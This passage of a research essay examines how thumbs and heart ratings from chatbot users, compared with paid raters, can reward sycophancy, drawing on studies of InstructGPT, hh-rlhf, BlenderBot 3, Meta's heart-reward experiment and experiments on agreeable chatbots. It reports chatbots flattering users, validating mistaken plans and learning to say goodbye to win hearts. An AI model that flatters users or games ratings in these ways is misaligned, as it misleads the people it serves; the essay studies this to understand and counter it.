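Screening may also matter less than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers without screening them. These contractors agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, slightly more than the screened group did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as that group. Both groups were paid contractors doing the same job, so the result can't be extended to users.

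Bai and colleagues also had some workers review comparisons that other workers had made in their own conversations. They had hoped to measure quality by how often the reviewer agreed with the original worker, but agreement was a poor measure. Workers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated answers is harder. The reviews could have shown whether people prefer agreeable answers more strongly in their own conversations than in other people's, but the researchers did not report this.

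### Recent accounts of rater practice

Developers still use annotators with written guidelines. Han and colleagues (2025) call this the traditional method but object that expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities, so they also trained on users' heart reactions.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the tasks behind three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website vote between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which is meant to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. In hh-rlhf, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, workers chose answers "as if they had written the requests". Bai and colleagues specify that the workers had written the requests themselves.

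Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends partly on who makes the judgement, which examples they see and what they have to decide. They suggest that a visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for whatever she personally likes, while an annotator for Community Alignment may think more deliberately about values. This explanation is plausible, but the groups judged different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

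### The thumbs button

Chatbot companies give users much less guidance. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a help page for its Gemini chatbot, describes two buttons below each answer, "Good response" and "Bad response". Users can add a reason or a comment. Google suggests sending feedback about answers that are inaccurate or seem unsafe, but it doesn't define a good response. A user could reasonably press "Good response" because an answer was correct, kind, funny or short.

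OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions thumbs ratings only to explain what may happen to the data. If a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if she has opted out of training. When a user gives Claude's answer a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. A developer who receives the baker's thumbs-up can therefore read everything she wrote about her savings and budget, but if she leaves no comment, the developer won't know what she liked about the answer.

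*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined how ChatGPT's feedback buttons worked in 2023 and 2024. In May 2023, pressing either thumb opened a box for comments, with checkboxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, a thumbs-down opened a list of categories instead. Users couldn't change a rating once they had sent it.

ChatGPT sometimes asked its users to compare answers. A user who requested a new answer could say whether it was better or worse than the old one, and by 2024 ChatGPT occasionally showed two answers side by side. Comparing answers is closer to a paid rater's task than giving a thumbs rating is, since the user has read both answers.

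Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Three quarters had given a thumbs rating, but only 152 had written a comment. The researchers asked only those 152 about their motives, so the survey can't explain ratings given without a comment. The most common main motive was contributing to AI development, followed by commenting on a particular use and reporting technical problems. Respondents were mostly young and came partly from AI forums, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users in general. Some reactions may have little to do with quality. Han and colleagues noticed that users of Meta's assistant often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly.

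Companies don't check thumbs ratings the way they might check a contractor's work. At Google, trained staff review feedback, but the company describes their job as finding and fixing problems and doesn't mention checking whether the user rated the answer fairly. Usually only one user reads a given answer, so there is no second rating to compare hers with. Most of the comparisons that trained InstructGPT also had only one rater, but OpenAI could correct its contractors' general approach through training and the chat room. By contrast, only 11 percent of the survey respondents who had written comments recalled hearing back from the company.

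### Three positions a rater can be in

The contractors who judged strangers' requests and the workers who judged their own conversations are both paid raters, but each group differs from users in its own way.

| | Worker judging a stranger's conversation | Worker judging her own conversation | User judging an answer about her own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | InstructGPT contractors | hh-rlhf workers | ChatGPT or Gemini users |
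| Knows what the request meant | Has to infer it | Yes | Yes |
| Has a stake in the answer | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Instructions | Detailed | Brief, with a longer page available | No definition of a good answer |
| Answers to compare | 4 to 9 | 2 | Usually none |
| Pay | Yes | Yes, mostly per task | No |
| Check on judgement | Screening against researchers' rankings | Spot checks of writing only | No routine check |

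Suppose a paid rater and a user each read the praise for the bakery plan. The rater has never met the baker. She can see that the budget leaves out wages and an oven, and she has no reason to feel flattered. But she doesn't know whether the baker has already borrowed an oven from an aunt.

An hh-rlhf worker who asks about opening a bakery may have invented the plan to have something to talk about, so the chatbot is praising a plan she doesn't intend to carry out. Workers could ask about real problems, and some probably did, but they had to keep thinking of new things to say. Bai and colleagues sent them suggestions, such as asking the chatbot whether it had a family. For a separate task about harmful answers, they suggested asking why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. Unlike a user with a sincere misconception, a worker who asks this knows the premise is false and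 is waiting for the chatbot to object.

The baker herself knows about the aunt's oven, if there is one. She has also invested $40,000 in the plan and hopes it will work, and she sees only one answer.

These positions affect how far Sharma and colleagues' results apply to users. They analyzed workers' choices in hh-rlhf, where each worker was also the user, so workers were rewarding agreement with views they had expressed themselves, sincerely or not. This makes the analysis more relevant to thumbs ratings than it would be if the workers had judged strangers' conversations. But the workers still had instructions, pay and two answers to choose from, and they usually had less at stake than the baker.

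The misconception test is further from a user's situation because its raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the ratings more reliable. A user who had stated the misconception would have to admit her own mistake to prefer the correction.

The workers also read the correction next to the sycophantic answer, so even a worker who had always believed the claim had a reason to doubt it. A user who receives only the sycophantic answer gets no such warning. She might give it a thumbs-up even if she would have chosen the correction after seeing both. The share of workers who preferred the correction therefore can't be used to predict how many users would give either answer a thumbs-up.

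Some differences could make users more reliable than these workers. Sharma and colleagues gave the workers almost no instructions beyond asking which answer was better, and told them not to check facts elsewhere. Users can look up a claim before rating an answer, and may know the subject well. The test doesn't show how many users would check, or whether checking would outweigh their attachment to what they had said.

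### What users can judge better

Paid raters have weaknesses too, according to developers who employed them. Bai and colleagues say that paying Mechanical Turk workers a fixed amount per task encouraged quicker conversations. These workers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the core group's comparisons in a typical week. Freelancers from Upwork could charge by the hour, and the researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from them, but the freelancers produced less data.

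Workers in a hurry may reward an answer for sounding confident, which would fit the strong effect of assertiveness in the hh-rlhf analysis. Bai and colleagues give an example involving a preference model trained on such choices. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web, and the other is a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors. The researchers considered the honest answer better, but the preference model scored the detailed one much higher. The mistake was the model's, as no worker judged that pair. Bai and colleagues point out that people wrote both answers, whereas the model was trained only on answers written by chatbots, which may explain why it failed so badly.

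A user knows what she wanted. If she asks for a program that sorts her invoices, she can run it and see whether it works. A paid rater, who has never seen the user's files, might prefer a neater program that fails on them. The survey gives some evidence that users care about such failures. When users who had written comments were asked which feedback was most useful for improving ChatGPT, they mentioned technical faults and performance most often, and also accuracy. But users who only click a thumb may have other concerns.

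Users' feedback has also helped make a chatbot more truthful. OpenAI trained reward models on ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with additional labelled comparisons. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, these reward models made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. Because the two kinds of data were combined, the result doesn't show how much the users contributed, but it counts against the idea that user feedback can only teach a chatbot to please users.

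Users have the greatest advantage over paid raters when an answer can fail before they rate it. Broken code usually fails within minutes, and the user can wait until then to rate it. The baker may not discover that her budget left out an oven until she has resigned and signed a lease, whereas a contractor who read the budget next to a correction could have spotted the omission immediately.

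## Which users click, and what does a model learn from their clicks?

A user whose program crashes knows that the chatbot's code was wrong, but she probably won't press the thumbs-down button. She is more likely to paste the error message into the chat and ask for a fix, so the thumbs data doesn't include her judgement. A chatbot trained on thumbs ratings learns only from the few users who click and the answers they rate. If flattery makes users more likely to click, a flattering answer can get better ratings than one that satisfied more of its readers.

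### How often users click

Even people who use a chatbot for work rarely rate it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. In nine weeks, 372 programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. A language model classified about 7 percent of the programmers' messages as negative and 1 percent as positive, so programmers showed signs of frustration or satisfaction in the chat far more often than they gave a thumbs rating. Nam and colleagues suggest that people complain in the chat because they need a better answer, but gain nothing from praising a good one. Pressing a button interrupts their work without improving the answer.

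In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese assistant. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times but openly complained 199 times. They also repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Not every repeated request is a complaint, although the researchers had a language model check the cases their rules flagged.

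Clicks were more common on BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31 percent of the chatbot's users rated at least one message. Many of them were probably trying out a research project, so they may have been more willing to help than someone who only wants an email drafted.

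In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily ChatGPT users were more likely to have given a thumbs rating than less frequent users, though the association was weak. Heavy users also see more answers, so they have more chances to rate. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through ChatGPT's interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. More than half of those who had given thumbs ratings said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT. This frequency is hard to reconcile with the rates in companies' logs, so the survey either attracted unusually keen raters or recorded how often people think they click.

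The balance between positive and negative ratings varies widely between chatbots. BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3 percent of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent. About three quarters of the thumbs ratings for Claude were positive in late 2024, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). But *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot for which the figure was 34 percent. Its users may have been unhappier than Claude's, or its happy users may have clicked less.

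### How clicks can reverse a preference

Morandi and Viswanathan describe this ambiguity formally. Let Y be 1 if a user finds an answer satisfactory and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user rates it. The developer wants to know E[Y], the share of all answers that satisfied their readers. The average rating estimates E[Y | R = 1], the share among rated answers. The two differ whenever satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates.

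A little algebra shows by how much. Suppose that a share q of readers are satisfied, that a satisfied reader gives a thumbs-up with probability a, and that a dissatisfied reader gives a thumbs-down with probability b. If nobody presses the wrong button, then

(thumbs-up) / (thumbs-down) = q/(1 − q) × a/b

The factor q/(1 − q) depends on how many readers the answer satisfied, and a/b depends only on their clicking habits.

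Morandi and Viswanathan give a corrected figure of 83 percent for the chatbot with 34 percent positive ratings. Both numbers come from an earlier publication of theirs, and the 83 percent is a statistical estimate. If it is right, the formula implies that dissatisfied users clicked between nine and ten times as often as satisfied ones. Such a large distortion would badly mislead a company about its chatbot's performance, but it might do little harm in training. If a/b were the same for every answer, all the scores would be lowered together, and the answer that satisfied more readers would still score higher.

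The order can change when a/b depends on the answer. In an invented example, a company shows an honest answer, such as the correction of the baker's budget, to 100,000 people and a flattering one to another 100,000.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 200 |
| Dissatisfied readers | 40,000 | 50,000 |
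| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Thumbs-down | 120 | 50 |
| Positive share of ratings | 33% | 80% |

The honest answer satisfied 10,000 more people, yet its ratings look far worse. The example assumes that users are more likely to click thumbs up when they have just read something kind, and that users who dislike a criticism are more likely to click thumbs down than users who dislike a compliment. Both assumptions are plausible, but a developer would have to test them.

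If only one of the honest answer's click rates matched the flattering answer's, the flattering answer would still have a higher share of positive ratings. If satisfied readers of the honest answer also clicked at 0.4 percent, it would get 240 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, or 67 percent positive. If only its dissatisfied readers changed, clicking at 0.1 percent, it would get 60 and 40, or 60 percent. With both changes, it would get 240 and 40, or 86 percent, and overtake the flattering answer. The flattering answer scores higher here when its a/b is more than 1.5 times the honest answer's, because the odds of satisfying a reader are 60 to 40 for the honest answer and 50 to 50 for the flattering one. In the table, the flattering answer's a/b is twelve times the honest answer's.

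A developer who trains only on positive reactions, as Meta did with hearts, can ignore the thumbs-down rows. The honest answer then gets 60 reactions and the flattering one 200. Raising the honest answer's thumbs-up rate to 0.4 percent is now enough to reverse the result, 240 to 200. But the flattering answer also wins with a much smaller advantage, as soon as its satisfied readers click more than 1.2 times as often as the honest answer's.

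The developer sees the clicks but not how many readers were satisfied, and many combinations of satisfaction and click rates would produce the same clicks. The honest answer would also get 60 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down if it had satisfied only 20,000 people, with 0.3 percent of them clicking and 0.15 percent of the other 80,000. Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they tried to correct for differences in who clicks. They used a public dataset of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the users' true opinions, and simulated which users would click. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true share of satisfied users by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic missed it by 4 to 13 points when given rough assumptions about click rates. With only vague assumptions, such models missed it by 22 to 33 points.

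Their method estimates how satisfied users are overall. The simulated click rates depended on the topic and on whether the user was satisfied, but not on whether the answer was flattering. This kind of correction therefore wouldn't fix the ratings in the table, where both answers are about the same topic.

A company might instead pay people to read the conversations and judge whether the silent users were satisfied. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through recipes and repairs, casts doubt on that idea. Three annotators read transcripts and rated each conversation from the user's perspective, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the users' own (0.24). Users' satisfaction evidently depended on things the annotators couldn't see in the transcripts,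 or on tastes they didn't share.

### What happens when shops ask for reviews

Researchers have studied volunteers' ratings for longer in online shopping than for chatbots. Product ratings often form a J shape, with many at the top of the scale, some at the bottom and few in between. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) attributes this to two kinds of selection. People with moderate experiences tend not to write reviews, which leaves few ratings in the middle. People also buy things they expect to like, which raises the ratings overall.

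*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) uses 238,809 reviews from four large online retailers to compare reviews that customers wrote on their own initiative with reviews they wrote after an email request. The requested reviews gave one or two stars much less often and four or five stars more often, while the share of three-star reviews hardly changed. Customers who reviewed these retailers without being asked were therefore disproportionately people with complaints. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites later studies in which requests made ratings less extreme and brought in more customers with moderate experiences.

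Both kinds of selection could affect a chatbot's ratings. A user who finds an answer fairly good has little reason to click, and she can't express "fairly good" with two buttons anyway. People who dislike a chatbot's manner may stop using it, leaving the ratings to those who like it. If a company made its chatbot more flattering and some users left in irritation, later ratings would look better partly because those critics had gone.

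Shopping reviews are an imperfect comparison because customers write them for other customers, often after seeing what others wrote, whereas a thumbs rating goes only to the company. The shopping studies also measured how selection changes the average rating, not whether flattery attracts more clicks than criticism. They do suggest asking randomly chosen users as a remedy. ChatGPT's occasional requests to choose between two answers come closer to this than the thumbs buttons do, because OpenAI decides when to ask.

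### Hostile users and honest mistakes

Xu and colleagues at Meta worried that people would deliberately teach BlenderBot 3 to misbehave. To find these people, the researchers used an automatic filter for offensive or unsafe messages. They called a conversation adversarial if the filter flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations met this test.

Hostile users clicked less often than others. In adversarial conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5 percent of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.6 percent in other conversations. They gave a thumbs-down to about 1.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent.

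Xu and colleagues then asked paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the same messages as good or bad, with three workers judging each message. The workers approved of 89.7 percent of the messages that users had liked and 82.5 percent of those that users hadn't rated, so a thumbs-up added only a little information. Thumbs-down ratings added more, since the workers approved of only 38.4 percent of the messages that users had marked as off topic. Even in adversarial conversations, the workers approved of 80.9 percent of the liked messages, so most hostile users seem to have rated sincerely.

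The researchers trained classifiers on user ratings and on crowdworker labels, then tested them on messages about which all three workers had agreed. A classifier trained on some 94,000 user ratings was right 80.7 percent of the time, while one trained on only about 23,000 crowdworker labels was right 88.8 percent of the time. This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because their judgement also defined the correct answers. If users wanted something the workers didn't value, a classifier that had learned it would have lost accuracy.

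Removing suspicious users raised the first classifier's accuracy to 82.0 percent. The researchers checked how often each user's ratings disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other ratings, and discarded the ratings of users who disagreed too often. This is a reasonable defence against a minority of pranksters, but it can't correct a taste that most raters share. If most people who clicked liked flattery, the model would learn to predict a thumbs-up for it, and the method would tend to discard the ratings of users who kept marking flattery down.

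User ratings improved the chatbot. Xu and colleagues used a classifier trained only on those ratings to label BlenderBot's past messages as good or bad, then trained a small version of the chatbot on the labels. Their main reward model, which was also trained on data from crowdworkers, rated 89.5 percent of the new version's answers as good, up from 83.3 percent. Training directly on the raw clicks raised the figure only to 85.1 percent. The gain is evidence that ordinary users can teach a chatbot something that paid workers also value. But BlenderBot 3 made crude mistakes, and most thumbs-down ratings were for messages that made no sense or strayed from the topic, which anyone can spot. When a chatbot seldom makes such mistakes, its ratings may depend more on its tone and on whether the user likes its verdict.

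More recent clicks still have a good deal to do with accuracy. Hong and colleagues sorted the liked and disliked answers in their benchmark by what had gone right or wrong, mostly using language models. Accuracy was the main reason for success, and wordiness was the most common fault. They also asked five language models to predict whether a user had liked an answer. The predictions improved by an average of 4.5 percentage points when the models first inferred from the conversation what kind of person the user was. Some of what a reward model learns from clicks may therefore reflect the kind of user who clicked.

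### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues went further than these studies by training a modern chatbot on users' reactions and releasing it to some of Meta's users. They also considered thumbs ratings but chose heart reactions, partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to come back.

To measure this, they looked at the share of messages that new users reacted to on their first day, and at whether those users were active one to two weeks later. They adjusted for differences such as how many messages each user had sent. Users whose share of messages given hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of returning. For the same increase in thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5 percent higher, and for thumbs-down ratings, 7 percent lower. The difference for hearts is equivalent to going from a 50 percent chance of returning to about 52 percent.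 That is a small difference for a large change in behaviour, since only about one message in a thousand got a heart. People who already enjoyed the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the link doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring anyone back.

The hearts came disproportionately from recommendations, personal writing and what Han and colleagues call AI bonding, in which users treat the chatbot as a companion. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, and that self-expression was a small share. If people use Meta's assistant in a similar way, its hearts provide much more information about companionship than about most of its work.

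The loved messages that the researchers read included warm farewells, encouragement, and factual answers that users apparently believed were correct. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model trained on these data scored the one with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

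The reward model was much worse at recognising other qualities. It distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they left the bias in place and relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

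The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with best-of-4 sampling, varying only the weight on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

| Result | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
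| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, on top of roughly 1,000. The 9.7 percent increase is about 97 extra hearts, with a margin of error from 7 to 187. That margin may be too narrow, because the researchers treated every message as independent even though one user can give many hearts. The live test measures satisfaction only among people who react, so it can't show whether the other 99.9 percent of messages got better or worse.

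Helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' pairwise comparisons. Only differences between such scores are meaningful, so the losses of 4 and 16 percent that Han and colleagues describe are a poor guide. If every answer had lost 0.25, the larger of the two losses, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the original version's answer about 56 percent of the time. The smaller loss, 0.07, corresponds to about 52 percent. Annotators would have noticed the change in the most heavily trained version, though not in every answer.

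The chatbot's tone changed most visibly. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions with a heart reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The farewells show that a model can learn the wrong behavior from clicks. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues found no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, although "bye" had already become almost three times as common. They suggest counting the heart reward only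 when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, so that a farewell would be rewarded only where it fits, but they left this for later work.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. Neither cheerfulness nor a premature goodbye is sycophantic in itself, since a chatbot can cheerfully correct the baker's budget. But the experiment had some of the conditions for sycophancy. Users rewarded encouragement, and the reward model barely distinguished true statements from false ones, so encouraging a bad plan might have scored about as well as encouraging a good one. The researchers could have checked this by giving all three versions the kinds of tests that Sharma and colleagues used. Hearts may also exaggerate the effect of a thumbs-up, because a user has to hold down on a message to find the heart, and it expresses affection more than approval.

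### Which answers get a thumbs-up

In a small study of Meta's character chats, Nie and colleagues found that a thumbs-up classifier and their annotator-trained preference model mostly agreed on which versions of a character were better. They still kept the classifier out of reinforcement learning because a chatbot could raise its score without giving better answers. They had also found several biases in what users rated, and an experiment had failed.

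In a bias that resembles the problem with hearts, users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character said things like "thank you" or "have a good night". Nie and colleagues call this flattery and say that it reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. But wishing someone a good night doesn't endorse a mistaken belief or a poor plan, so their observation is stronger evidence that thumbs ratings can reward pleasantries than that they reward false agreement.

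The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict a rating from the type of conversation alone. When a chatbot writes several answers to the same request, this shortcut gives them all much the same score, so the main harm is that the scores are less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. It could do more harm if the chatbot learned to steer people towards the kinds of conversation that get better ratings. The classifier also relied too heavily on how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which the latest answer can't change either.

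Another bias does affect the choice between answers. When the character asked users what they wanted, they often left that message unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the full answer that followed, even though the question may have made that answer possible. As a result, the classifier scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Training a chatbot on such scores would discourage it from asking the baker whether she had budgeted for wages and encourage it to go straight to a verdict.

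## What does a rating given on the spot leave out?

Users who rate an answer usually do so while it is still on the screen. The baker can give the praise a thumbs-up within seconds, months before she learns whether the bakery covers its rent. Her click records her immediate satisfaction, which is how the answer feels when she reads it, but not her later satisfaction, which is how she would rate it once she knew how things had turned out. Neither is the same as benefit, since people can stay grateful for advice that harmed them.

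An immediate rating can be too favourable because the consequences haven't happened yet, because the user can't see the error, or because she enjoys being agreed with. The baker still has her savings when she rates the answer. Her budget left out wages from the start, but she may not know it should include them. Even if she half suspects something is missing, it's pleasant to hear that she is brave.

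These causes often act together, but they need different remedies. Asking the baker again in a year would capture the consequences her first rating missed. It would reveal an error only if something had exposed it by then, and a false claim about history might never cause her any trouble. It might not correct for her enjoyment at all if she remembered the chatbot's encouragement fondly.

The timing of a rating matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Who's in Charge?* describes Claude users who sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot and later regretted sending them.

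### People discussing their own conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agreement affects both ratings and behaviour, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

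In the other two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being someone in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either took this person's side or agreed with Reddit. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales when the answer took the person's side.

| Effect of an agreeable answer | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
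|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People discussing their own conflicts rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, but were about 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, by 0.43 points for its competence and 0.45 for its integrity. In the imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeable answer apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three quarters of the others.

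A rating collected at the end of these conversations would have favoured the chatbot that made people less willing to apologise. It's less clear that those people were worse off, because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and didn't follow the relationships afterwards. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and a participant who had done nothing wrong may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm because the Reddit verdict provides a rough standard of who was at fault.

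Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. They often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that participants described the other version this way about as often. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers also varied the tone of the answers, but a warm, informal style did not change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

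### Comparisons with neutral and ordinary chatbots

One chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so the difference in ratings could come from disliking criticism as much as from liking agreement. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral answers as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides and had the same tone instructions as the sycophantic one.

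In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. They rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on making them feel valued. Ratings for practical information didn't differ significantly, so people evidently enjoyed the agreement itself.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise. But the two teams asked different questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure willingness to repair the relationship.

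Users of a real product would compare a new version with the ordinary chatbot they already know. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy above agreement, an ordinary one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The version that put accuracy first ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7 percent, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

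Participants gave the accurate version an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, well below the ordinary version's 4.41. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, they would discourage a frank chatbot but do little to reward flattery beyond the usual level. That level is already high, since the ordinary version took the user's side 71.7 percent of the time in a test where 50 percent is neutral.

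With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's bluntness. They also had few chances to catch a factual error while discussing the four-day week. The accurate version's low score therefore doesn't show that people would knowingly choose a less accurate chatbot.

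### What people enjoy and what changes their minds

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with one that challenged them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

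*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but thought the challenging ones highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they were also more likely to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

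In the third experiment, the researchers separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, and others only agreed or disagreed. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided choice of facts did most to make attitudes more extreme. A rating based on enjoyment would therefore measure validation and miss the choice of facts. Users who disliked gushing praise might rate it low and still give a high rating to a calm answer that left out every fact against their view.

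These shifts are small, and a more extreme opinion isn't necessarily a mistaken one. In a three-week comparison of sycophantic and neutral chatbots, Ibrahim and colleagues also found no significant increase in people's certainty or in how highly they rated themselves against the average person. But if a chatbot does make someone's views on gun control too extreme, she is unlikely to correct her rating later, because no event will show her that this happened.

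### Rating the answer after the outcome

Shopping advice is easier to check, because the buyer soon finds out whether the product does what she wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this to test a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The idea is to let the evaluator see a simulated outcome before judging the chatbot. Without one, she has to predict the outcome herself, and the chatbot can influence her prediction. In simplified form, the two judgements are

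foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Each s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well things turn out for the user in that state, given what she decides to do. The term b(s) is the evaluator's belief in s after reading the chatbot's answer. The term w(s) is the probability of s according to a separate world model, which can predict it without the answer as input.

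Suppose a successful bakery is worth 1 to the baker, a failed one −1, and staying in her job while she redoes the budget 0. The praise convinces her that she has an 80 percent chance of success, so resigning seems to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she prefers the praise to the correction. The world model estimates her chance at 30 percent, which makes resigning worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. By that estimate, the correction is the better answer because it keeps her in her job. The estimate could be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise it by flattering her.

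Liang and colleagues tried the method on chatbots that advised simulated customers. In the main task, a language model played a shopper who wanted, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. She then bought one product or none, and the world model showed whether her purchase had the feature she wanted. After seeing this outcome, the evaluator, also played by a language model, compared two such conversations and chose the one with better service. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons in the usual ways, through a reward model or by direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices that the evaluator had made before seeing any outcome.

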